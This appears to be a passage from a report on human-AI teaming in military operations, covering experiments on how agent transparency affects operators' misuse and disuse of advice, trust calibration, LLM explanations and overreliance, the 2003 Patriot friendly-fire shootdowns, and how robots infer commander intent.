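*Supporting Human-AI Teaming* names systems that learn during use as a new obstacle to understanding accurately how an agent works. An operator may have learned in training that the agent always avoids the airfield, but after a month of corrections from other operators, the agent may avoid it only when aircraft are due. Each of the agent's explanations could be accurate when given and still contradict what the operator remembers.

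For ordinary software updates, Holder and colleagues ask whether users can run the old and new versions side by side, return to the old one or accept only some of the changes. In practice, they write, users often assume that an update is an improvement. If an agent changes a little every day, there is no obvious time to issue release notes. The military could let the agent learn only between missions, so that the briefing can cover what has changed. But the agent would then repeat a mistake all night, even after the operator had corrected it at 18:45.

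## What experiments on transparent interfaces found

Researchers study how much information an agent should show by giving people the same kind of decision with different displays and comparing the results. The main Army experiments used three agents: a planner based on IMPACT, the infantry squad's supply robot, and RoboLeader in the convoy.

A better display should help operators accept more of the agent's good recommendations and reject more of its bad ones. A display that only makes the agent look competent would lead them to accept more of both. An overall score for correct decisions can hide this difference, so the most informative experiments count misuse (accepting bad recommendations) and disuse (rejecting good ones) separately.

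### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct uncrewed air, ground and naval vehicles (UxVs) in 24 base-defence missions. For each mission, the agent recommended two plans with different vehicles, routes and sensors, and ranked plan A first. Participants also received messages about the commander's intent and changes in the situation. Given these messages, plan A was the right choice in 63% of missions and plan B in the other 37%.

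Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added projected outcomes and uncertainty. Misuse and disuse were lower with the second and third displays than with the first. Participants reported more trust in the agent with the third display than with the first. Their workload and response time did not get worse.

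Misuse and disuse both fell, which is good evidence that the fuller displays helped people tell which plan was better. If the displays had only made people more willing to agree with the agent, disuse would have fallen but misuse would have risen.

The third display was the only one that included uncertainty and projections, so the experiment could not show which addition raised trust. Barnes and colleagues highlight the higher trust when the display included uncertainty.

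### Separating uncertainty from projection

A follow-up study by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, separated projections from uncertainty. It used the same kind of base-defence task with a revised display. One version showed plans and reasons, another added projections, and a third added both projections and uncertainty. Every version included reasons, so the experiment did not retest the value of showing them.

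Participants made the best decisions with the fullest display. Their workload did not increase, but they took significantly longer to respond as the agent showed more information, probably because they had more to read.

In 2016, Barnes and three other members of the Army team concluded that the effect of uncertainty information in this study needed further research. Barnes and colleagues later wrote that it improved performance overall, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's preferred plan when the alternative was right. Correct acceptances followed the same trend.

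The two displays that added projections both led to significantly better decisions than the one that showed only plans and reasons. This is evidence that showing projections helps. One of the two also showed uncertainty, and testing whether that helped requires comparing it with the display that had projections but no uncertainty. The display with uncertainty had the highest score, so showing uncertainty may have helped, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for projections.

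The results for trust are also mixed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more when it showed more. But Barnes and colleagues found no significant rise in reported trust when the display included uncertainty. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, concludes that trust increased with transparency only up to a point and that showing uncertainty did not raise it further. Trust in an agent's analysis is narrower than trust in the agent as a whole, so these results may not conflict.

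### Watching a robot

In a 2017 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a supply robot through its display while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Their task did not include accepting or rejecting plans. The researchers asked them what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

Each participant used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's current state and goal, and the others added, in turn, the main reason for its action, its projections, and its uncertainty. The projections included the robot's resource use and arrival time. Auras around symbols showed uncertainty.

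People understood the robot's reasons better when they also saw its projections, perhaps because the projections made its choices easier to follow. They also predicted its future state better. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons and about 10% of the variation in their trust.

Adding uncertainty did not improve understanding or prediction any further. Trust fell slightly, but not significantly. Workload was similar with all four displays.

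This robot is therefore the clearest case where showing uncertainty brought no benefit. But participants who were shown uncertainty about an obstacle could not reroute the robot or choose another plan, so the experiment doesn't show that this information is useless for decisions.

The earlier study of the robot found no significant differences in situation awareness between displays, so the evidence for showing the robot's projections comes mostly from the later experiment.

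### A reason and a time stamp

Each operator in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments used one of three displays, with 20 people per display. The first showed only RoboLeader's proposals, the second added a short reason, and the third also showed how old the report behind that reason was. RoboLeader's proposals were right 66% of the time.

| Average per operator | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and time |
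|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: bad detours accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: good detours rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| First experiment: correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| First experiment: trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Second experiment: bad detours accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: good detours rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
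| Second experiment: correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Second experiment: trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, the short reason had a large effect on misuse compared with no reason, with an effect size of 0.55 (0.1 is usually considered small and 0.5 large). The difference between the short reason and the reason with a time was 0.43.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Of the eight operators who accepted all six bad detours, six had seen no reasons. Of the 17 who accepted none, 15 had seen reasons, with or without the time stamp. Six of the 12 people who made no mistakes of either kind had the time stamp, so it evidently didn't confuse everyone. This fits the researchers' suspicion that its meaning was ambiguous, since those who read it correctly may have had no trouble.

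The short reason had less effect on the total score. Operators who saw it made 1.6 more correct decisions than those who saw no reason, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Two thirds of the proposals were good, and operators accepted nearly all of these without a reason, so a reason could hardly improve most of the decisions that made up the score.

Operators who saw the short reason without the time performed best, but they gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Those who also saw the time trusted it significantly more and tended to feel less rushed and less frustrated, but they accepted more than twice as many bad detours. If the designers had chosen a display by asking users, they would probably have rejected the one that worked best.

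Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) also used eye tracking to study why people accepted bad advice. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, they conclude that operators who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed. But the operators with the most information, which included the time stamp, reported the least time pressure, which is hard to reconcile with being overwhelmed. They may have been confused without realising it.

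Complacency and confusion need different remedies, because the prompt to check the advice that a complacent operator needs would only give a confused operator more to read.

### When operators could see both routes

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. The agent's explanations were longer because they covered the hazards on both routes and how much weight each had in its recommendation. Misuse was now low whatever the agent showed, but operators rejected far more good detours than in the first experiment.

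Operators who saw no reasons accepted 54% of bad detours in the first experiment and 17% in the second. They rejected 7% of good detours in the first and 31% in the second. Because there were twice as many good detours as bad ones, the increase in good detours rejected was larger than the drop in bad detours accepted. Operators in the second experiment averaged 13.2 correct decisions, only slightly more than the 12 they would have made by accepting every detour.

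The instructions may partly explain this. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route, and the map showed no hazards on it. An operator who believed the hazard ahead was real had little reason to refuse the detour. In the second experiment, participants could see danger on both routes and had to weigh them, which gave them more opportunities to reject good advice. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is less reliable than one between groups in the same experiment.

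Reasons also affected operators differently. Before the second experiment, operators completed a questionnaire that measured how prone they were to complacency with automation. The more and less prone operators were similarly complacent without reasons, but the less prone did better when reasons were given. Reasons seemed to harm the more prone operators more than they helped anyone else. Operators with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also accepted more bad detours.

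### Five measures that can move separately

The table below shows what changed as each agent displayed more information. In the convoy rows, "no clear change" means no statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Response time | Workload | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: reasons, then projections with uncertainty | More | More | No longer | No heavier | Higher with the fullest display |
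| Stowers and colleagues: projections, then uncertainty | Tended to rise | Clearest improvement | Longer | No heavier | Mixed |
| First convoy experiment: adding a reason | No clear change | More | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| First convoy experiment: adding the time to the reason | No clear change | Less | No clear change | No clear change | Higher |
| Second convoy experiment: adding reasons | No clear change | No clear change | Slightly longer, not significant | Not compared here | No clear change |
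| Supply robot: projections, then uncertainty | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No heavier | Higher with projections only |

In the convoy experiment, the short reason greatly reduced misuse (accepting bad advice) but hardly affected disuse (rejecting good advice). This is probably because operators need some sign that a plan is wrong before they reject it, and a reason can provide one. Operators who have no objection to a plan can accept it without a reason, and will usually be right if the agent is fairly reliable.

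A longer message doesn't always slow a decision. It takes longer to read, but it may save the operator from looking for the same information elsewhere. In the first convoy experiment, operators took an average of 7.6 seconds to decide when the message included no reason and 7.5 seconds when it included one. In the second, where the explanations were longer, they took 10.9 seconds without a reason and 12.5 seconds with one. Some of the extra time may have gone into useful checking, so the slower decisions weren't necessarily worse.

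Workload ratings may also miss small increases, so finding no significant increase is only limited evidence that workload stayed the same. The convoy operators rated their workload once, after three missions that included several other tasks. Reading a few extra words at each of 18 decisions might barely affect that rating. The researchers estimated that 60 participants gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

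Trust ratings are a poor substitute for counting what people accept and reject. Reported trust can rise because the agent deserves it or because the display looks impressive, and it can fall when the agent's stated reasons reveal real mistakes. The convoy's agent was wrong a third of the time, so some loss of trust would have been sensible.

### Reviews of other experiments

Research outside these Army projects broadly supports showing operators more information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised the agent, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. But results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the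 extra information fitted into the main display.

Some experiments did find drawbacks to transparency. Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed people the accuracy of sensors and the uncertainty of software that identified targets. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency* reports that people identified more targets correctly and trusted the software more, but took longer and had a heavier workload. The benefits may still have outweighed the drawbacks, depending on how much time an operator has to identify a target.

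The review's average result is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation will help. In the convoy experiment, two displays that differed only by a time stamp had very different effects on misuse, yet both would count as transparent. Grouping them could make the effect of giving reasons look small, even though one display worked well and the other did not.

### Advice from language models

The Army experiments used explanations that researchers had written or designed. Language models generate their own explanations, often in fluent and confident prose. Experiments with these models have found that their explanations are more likely to persuade people.

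In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions using a model's responses. When a response included an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses when those responses cited sources or contained an inconsistent explanation.

These explanations reduced disuse but increased misuse, whereas Mercado's displays had reduced both. This might be because Mercado's participants could compare the explanation with messages from command that bore directly on the choice of plan, while someone reading an unfamiliar answer may have nothing to check it against except its own logic. Sources provided an outside check, and careful readers could spot inconsistencies, which were a warning sign.

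*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at judging which answers were right. Showing uncertainty helped here because it varied with the chance of a mistake.

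Neither experiment put people in charge of vehicles, and most military agents will advise on plans rather than factual questions. But the experiments give designers good reason not to assume that a language model's explanations will work like RoboLeader's few words about fog. An agent built on a language model could explain every detour in three paragraphs, and an operator might find its advice more convincing without being any better at judging it.

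A software-generated explanation can still help if it reflects the calculation behind the advice. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2016) in which a simulated robot explained its choices using its own probabilistic reasoning. In preliminary results, people who understood the basis of the robot's decisions misused it less and were more willing to rely on a low-ability robot when it was right.

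### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflicting findings on showing uncertainty. People defending the base had to choose between two plans, so learning that one of them depended on doubtful information could change their choice. People watching the supply robot had no such choice, so the same kind of information could distract them instead of helping.

Display format probably matters too. The base-defence display marked an uncertain value and gave the cause in words, while the robot's display used auras. Someone who reads that a weather report is old knows what to check, but an aura only shows that something is uncertain. The time stamp in the convoy experiment also used words, but they were unclear. The experiments didn't compare auras with text for the same robot and the same uncertainty, so they can't show how much of the difference came from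 the format.

Time pressure is a less convincing explanation for why a few extra words increased misuse, because the simulation stopped while operators considered a detour for the convoy. Those who saw the time stamp could have taken longer to work out what it meant. They took 8.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 for those who saw only the reason. Time pressure may still explain why information about uncertainty did not help people who had to monitor the robot and watch for threats.

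The operator's ability to check the advice probably explains more of the results than any other factor. It would explain why giving a reason reduced misuse in the first convoy experiment but added little once the map showed both routes. In Kim's experiment, where people had less to check an explanation against, explanations increased misuse.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either.

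On this account, a reason helps when it directs the operator to a fact they can verify quickly. "Dense fog ahead" helps if command has just reported on the fog, while "This route best balances the risks" is a reason that doesn't point to such a fact. The account doesn't fully explain why the time stamp increased misuse even though it gave operators one more fact to check. Operators can use a fact for checking only if they understand what it means.

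A robot's mistakes may affect people's view of it more than how much of its reasoning it shows, according to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*. In the article, Wright says that the usefulness of transparency depends on context and that researchers need to learn which tasks require a deeper understanding of the agent.

One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could give operators the same proposals but vary whether they can check the stated reason on another screen and whether they have 10 or 60 seconds to answer. If reasons help because operators check them, they should reduce misuse only when operators can check them and have enough time to do so. The researchers would also need to count rejected good proposals, since the second convoy experiment showed that operators who catch more mistakes can easily reject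 more good advice too.

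## How an operator's trust is matched to an agent's reliability

An operator's trust in an agent affects how closely they check its advice. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as accepting the agent's route without checking it.

Trust doesn't fully determine whether an operator relies on an agent. An operator may trust a route planner but lack the time to switch it on, or doubt the planner but accept its route because three alarms are sounding. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, situation awareness and confidence in one's own skill can also affect what the person does.

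Barnes and colleagues use "appropriate trust" to mean reliance that keeps misuse and disuse low. Lee and See focus on the attitude behind the reliance and how well it matches what the agent can do. Trust is well calibrated if its level fits the agent's capabilities. It has good resolution if it changes as much as those capabilities do. If an operator trusts an agent that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time, that trust has poor resolution. Specificity means trusting the right part of the system at the right moment, for example its route planner but not its target recognition, or its camera by day but not in fog.

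An operator's trust can be well calibrated on average but have poor specificity. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, with equal numbers of day and night missions. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but will probably check it too much by day and too little at night.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 66 are right, the same share as in the convoy experiments. Three operators respond in different ways.

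| Operator | Good recommendations accepted, out of 66 | Bad recommendations rejected, out of 34 | Correct decisions | Disuse | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 66 | 0 | 66 | 0% | 100% |
| Checks each recommendation | 60 | 24 | 84 | 9% | 29% |
| Accepts 70 at random | About 46 | About 10 | About 56 | 30% | 70% |

The operator who checks the recommendations rejects 6 of the 66 good ones (9% disuse) and accepts 10 of the 34 bad ones (29% misuse).

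The last two operators both accept 70 recommendations, but one makes 84 correct decisions and the other about 56. Counting how often they agree with the agent wouldn't reveal this difference, and a questionnaire might not either, since both might rate their trust in the agent at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. To see the difference, researchers have to know which recommendations were right, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible in a war.

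Chen and colleagues connect these counts to signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell a real signal from noise. Here the signal is a good recommendation. A common measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of good recommendations accepted) − z(share of bad recommendations accepted)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the operator who checks, the shares are 91% and 29%, so d′ is about 1.34 − (−0.54) = 1.88. For the operator who accepts at random, both shares are 70%, so d′ is 0. d′ measures how well an operator tells good advice from bad, separately from the operator's general willingness to accept advice.

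Chen and colleagues also list an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. A simple count of accepted and rejected plans would not show this. If it happened in 6 of the 24 correct rejections, the operator who checks would make 78 good decisions instead of 84.

The total also gives every mistake the same weight. An operator who accepted 50 of the good recommendations and rejected 32 of the bad ones would make 82 correct decisions, two fewer than the operator who checks, but would accept only 2 bad plans instead of 10. That difference might hardly matter if the plans were detours, but if they were air strikes, the more cautious operator would be much better. How much an operator should rely on an agent therefore depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how much harm they can do.

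### What makes people trust an agent

Some people are more trusting than others, whatever the circumstances. Barnes and colleagues distinguish this trait from a state, which is a response to a particular situation. Lee and See cite a questionnaire that measures trust in other people. When the same respondents took it seven months apart, their scores correlated at 0.56, so a trusting disposition is fairly stable but far from fixed. It matters most when people know little about the agent, and its influence gradually declines as they gain experience with it.

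People who readily trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a system can do. But in the second convoy experiment, operators who were more prone to complacency seemed to do worse when the agent gave its reasons. These conflicting results suggest that armies shouldn't choose operators by such a scale alone.

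Peter Hancock, Kristin Schaefer and their colleagues have studied what shapes trust in automation, partly through meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Barnes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that trust ratings are related to the automation's reliability, its perceived capabilities, the difficulty of the task and differences between individuals.

A correlation between trust and reliability is encouraging, but trust can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose people expect three agents to be right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the agents are actually right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The correlation is perfect, yet people overestimate every agent's reliability by 30 percentage points.

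An operator's experience with other machines also affects trust. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. An operator may therefore trust a new agent more because other systems worked well, or less because they failed.

### A robot that explains its decisions

In a 2016 experiment, Wang, Pynadath and Hill had people work with a simulated robot, and varied both its accuracy and whether it explained its decisions in text messages.

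The robot chose between actions by calculating their expected value. Suppose such a robot has to advise a soldier whether to cross a courtyard or go round it. It estimates a 10% chance that a sniper is watching, and assigns a penalty of 100 points to crossing under fire and 5 points to the delay of going round. Crossing has an expected penalty of 10% × 100 = 10 points, which is more than 5, so the robot recommends going round. It can use the same numbers to explain its advice, telling the soldier that it estimates a 10% risk of a sniper and that the delay has a lower expected penalty.

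The robot also modeled its human partner's preferences and updated the model when it saw the person's decisions. If the soldier keeps crossing the courtyard despite the advice, the robot may infer that the soldier loses more than 10 points from the delay. That inference could be wrong, because the soldier may instead know that the courtyard is safe.

Barnes and colleagues report that participants responded both to the robot's accuracy and to whether it explained itself. Those who understood its decisions relied on it more appropriately, even when its ability was low. A robot that is often wrong but sometimes right is a good test of calibration because an operator can't do well by always accepting its advice or always ignoring it.

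The results were preliminary, and the benefit depended on whether participants understood the robot. Researchers can randomly assign explanations but not understanding, so participants who understood the robot may also have been more attentive or better at the task. Some of their advantage might have come from those differences rather than from the explanation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

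Patriot is a US system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were successful, all against ballistic missiles, and the other two were these shootdowns.

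The Defense Science Board (2005) often could not establish the exact causes from the data, but it identified several failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also got little information from other air defence systems. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles.

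Even when software is very accurate, a large share of its alarms can be false if real threats are rare. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over the 41,000 flights in Iraq, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so about 3 in 10 of its missile alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be false. An operator who trusted the software as much in Iraq as in a large missile attack would trust it far too much.

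Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. According to Hawley, developers didn't fully fix the problem in software upgrades, and operators' training didn't cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An Army board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised routine drills over judgment, and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

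The operators also had little practice with aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had declined. MIT Technology Review reports that the control station showed the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon alone gives an operator little to check, and the best independent check, the system for identifying friendly aircraft, was also unreliable.

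Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. But he warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what their training and their organisation had taught them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in an organisational decision rather than in an individual's bias. On that view, the Patriot crews' error was probably not purely psychological. Teaching them about automation bias would have done little good while their drills still rewarded quick acceptance.

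Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that operators should always be more sceptical of their software would have helped in Iraq, but aboard the Vincennes it might have made no difference or done harm.

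### Who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. Usually, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

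Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

The evidence for this is weaker than the curve suggests. The rates include changes to a correct answer, which aren't a sign of bias. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. However, people with low confidence in their own ability seemed to use the AI's advice more accurately if they had a stronger background in AI, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

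Participants also took account of their own skill. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This is sensible. Someone who is bad at a task has more to gain from advice, so the same level of reliance can be appropriate for one operator and too high for another.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

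The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a general questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). An army that relied on that score would miss a large difference in behaviour. Answers to one question hinted at the difference, as the public agreed on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets on balance disagreed.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which suggests that disuse was a bigger problem than misuse, but this figure is probably too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds (five each) and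 received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so about 520 of the easier rounds included advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The analysis includes almost the same number, 516.

The lower misuse among cadets is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that military education caused it. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in practice (77% correct compared with 52%), although the statistical model accounted for this. They also took part three years after the public, when people had more experience with AI. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. These errors matter because, in one RoboLeader experiment, the agent's misses did more damage than its false alarms when operators had to find a safe route.

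Other research on military users has looked more at opinions than behaviour. Kahn and colleagues cite 2024 and 2025 studies by Lushenko and a co-author, which found that some military groups trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. The West Point results suggest that such views may carry over into decisions, but experienced officers using a real targeting system could behave differently from cadets answering a 12-minute survey.

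### Helping operators tell good advice from bad

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", as Hawley quotes it. A crew that sees the software succeed in every drill has no way to learn when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that gives some experimental support for this concern. It found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

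But training that includes many failures could teach operators to reject good advice. If an agent fails in half of the exercises but in only 2% of real missions, its operators may leave training with far too little trust. They need to learn what conditions cause failures as well as how often failures occur. A Patriot crew, for example, could practise with friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed, and learn on which flight paths the software tends to mistake aircraft for missiles.

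Another remedy is for the agent to show how confident it is in each recommendation. Suppose the agent that is right in 66 of 100 cases marks 50 recommendations as "high confidence", of which 45 are correct, and 50 as "low confidence", of which 21 are correct. An operator who accepts the first group and rejects the second would be right about 45 recommendations in the first and 29 in the second. That makes 74 correct decisions, compared with 66 for accepting everything. The labels help only because the groups differ in accuracy, and would be useless if each group contained 33 correct recommendations.

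The way an adviser is described can also lead people to trust it more than they should. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to similar members of the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers set the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Outside the experiment, giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible.

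Independent evidence, such as the messages from command in the convoy experiments, can help even if the agent's confidence estimates are wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about an algorithm's output and verify it independently. This takes time, so when an operator must respond within seconds, the system may have to present the independent evidence automatically.

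The second source must also be independent of the first, so a pilot's radio report is a better check on a radar track than another software tool that uses the same track. Armies could test a proposed check by feeding a known error into the agent and seeing whether the second source reveals it.

### Restoring trust after a failure

Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust AI more after a system fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Operators may then reject good advice long after engineers have fixed the fault. Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after such a failure, for instance through an explanation, an apology or a period of good performance.

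After a fault is repaired, the operator's trust should match the reliability of the repaired system, which may mean trusting it more or less than before. Suppose a drone's agent misidentifies three vehicles because dust has covered its camera. The message "The problem has been resolved" might restore the operator's trust, but it gives them nothing to check. A more useful message would state that dust affected the images between 14:00 and 15:00, list the identifications made in that hour and include a clear test image. The operator could then recheck those identifications and keep relying on the earlier ones.

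What operators know about an agent may affect how they react to its failures. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one. An operator who knows only that an agent has always been right may lose all confidence in it after one mistake. An operator who also understands how the agent works can see that a mistake caused by a dusty camera is no reason to doubt its route planning. However, stable trust could be dangerous if the failure is a sign of a wider problem.

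Researchers should therefore judge a trust repair by what operators do afterwards. If an apology raises trust ratings but leads operators to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice, it has only replaced disuse (rejecting good advice) with misuse (accepting bad advice). A better test would measure trust ratings and operators' acceptance of good and bad advice before the failure, just after it and after the repair, and would record whether the agent itself had improved.

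### When the agent or its surroundings change

An operator learns when to trust a particular version of an agent, and an update can make that knowledge harmful. Suppose an agent makes 100 route recommendations, and all 34 that involve fog are wrong while the other 66 are right. An operator who has learned this rejects the 34 and accepts the rest, making 100 correct decisions.

An update then fixes the problem with fog but introduces a fault that makes 10 of the other recommendations wrong. The agent now gets 90 answers right, up from 66. But if the operator keeps to the old habit, they reject 34 good recommendations and accept 10 bad ones. They then make only 56 correct decisions, so the team does much worse than before even though the agent is better. Telling the operator that the new version is "90% accurate" wouldn't solve this, because they need to know which recommendations have changed.

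The Army developed a new version of Patriot's software to fix many of the problems that appeared in Iraq. After such an update, testers would ideally give experienced crews some cases that the old version got wrong and others that only the new version gets wrong. Testing the software's overall accuracy would not show whether the crews had adjusted their trust.

Moving an unchanged agent to a new theatre can have a similar effect. Patriot's record against missiles gave little indication of how it would perform among thousands of friendly flights. An agent that recognises vehicles in a desert may do worse in a forest, and its confidence labels may become unreliable too. Commanders could require operators to check more of its advice at first and less as evidence from the new area accumulates. But they would need to find out whether the agent was right, and in combat that information may arrive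 late or never.

An enemy can also look for the agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent is right in 95% of tests and fails mainly when vehicles are under a certain kind of net. If the enemy starts putting that net over every vehicle, the agent could be wrong nearly all the time. The 95% figure was accurate for the mix of cases in the tests, which the enemy has changed. The enemy could also use decoys to build false trust. An operator who sees a decoy destroyed may count it as a success for the agent, and more experience would then make the operator's trust less accurate.

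Little is known about how quickly operators can adjust to an agent that keeps changing. Surveys such as Horowitz and Kahn's measure how people react to advice over ten rounds, but the adviser does not learn or change over weeks. Even an attentive operator may see too few cases to notice a change. If an agent's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, its next 20 recommendations still have a 12% chance of all being right. US Patriot units had only 11 engagements in the whole 2003 campaign, too few for their crews to learn the system's error rate from combat in time to prevent the shootdowns.

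## How an agent infers what its operator intends

An agent can follow an order exactly and still fail its operator. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a robot sent to the back door of a house to watch for people. The robot was slow, and when the enemy ran past it along the side of the house, it didn't recognise that this was important.

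The literal order was to go to the door and watch. The operator's immediate goal was to hear about any enemy leaving the back of the building. Both serve the commander's intent, which is the commander's statement of the purpose and desired end of an operation. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. The intent might have been to capture the fighters before they reached the next village.

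A robot that understood the immediate goal would have reported the runners. One that understood the commander's intent might have followed them, or stayed where it was if the commander cared more about hostages still in the house. Misjudging that intent can be worse than following the literal order, because a robot that chases one runner leaves the back door unwatched.

### How well people infer intent

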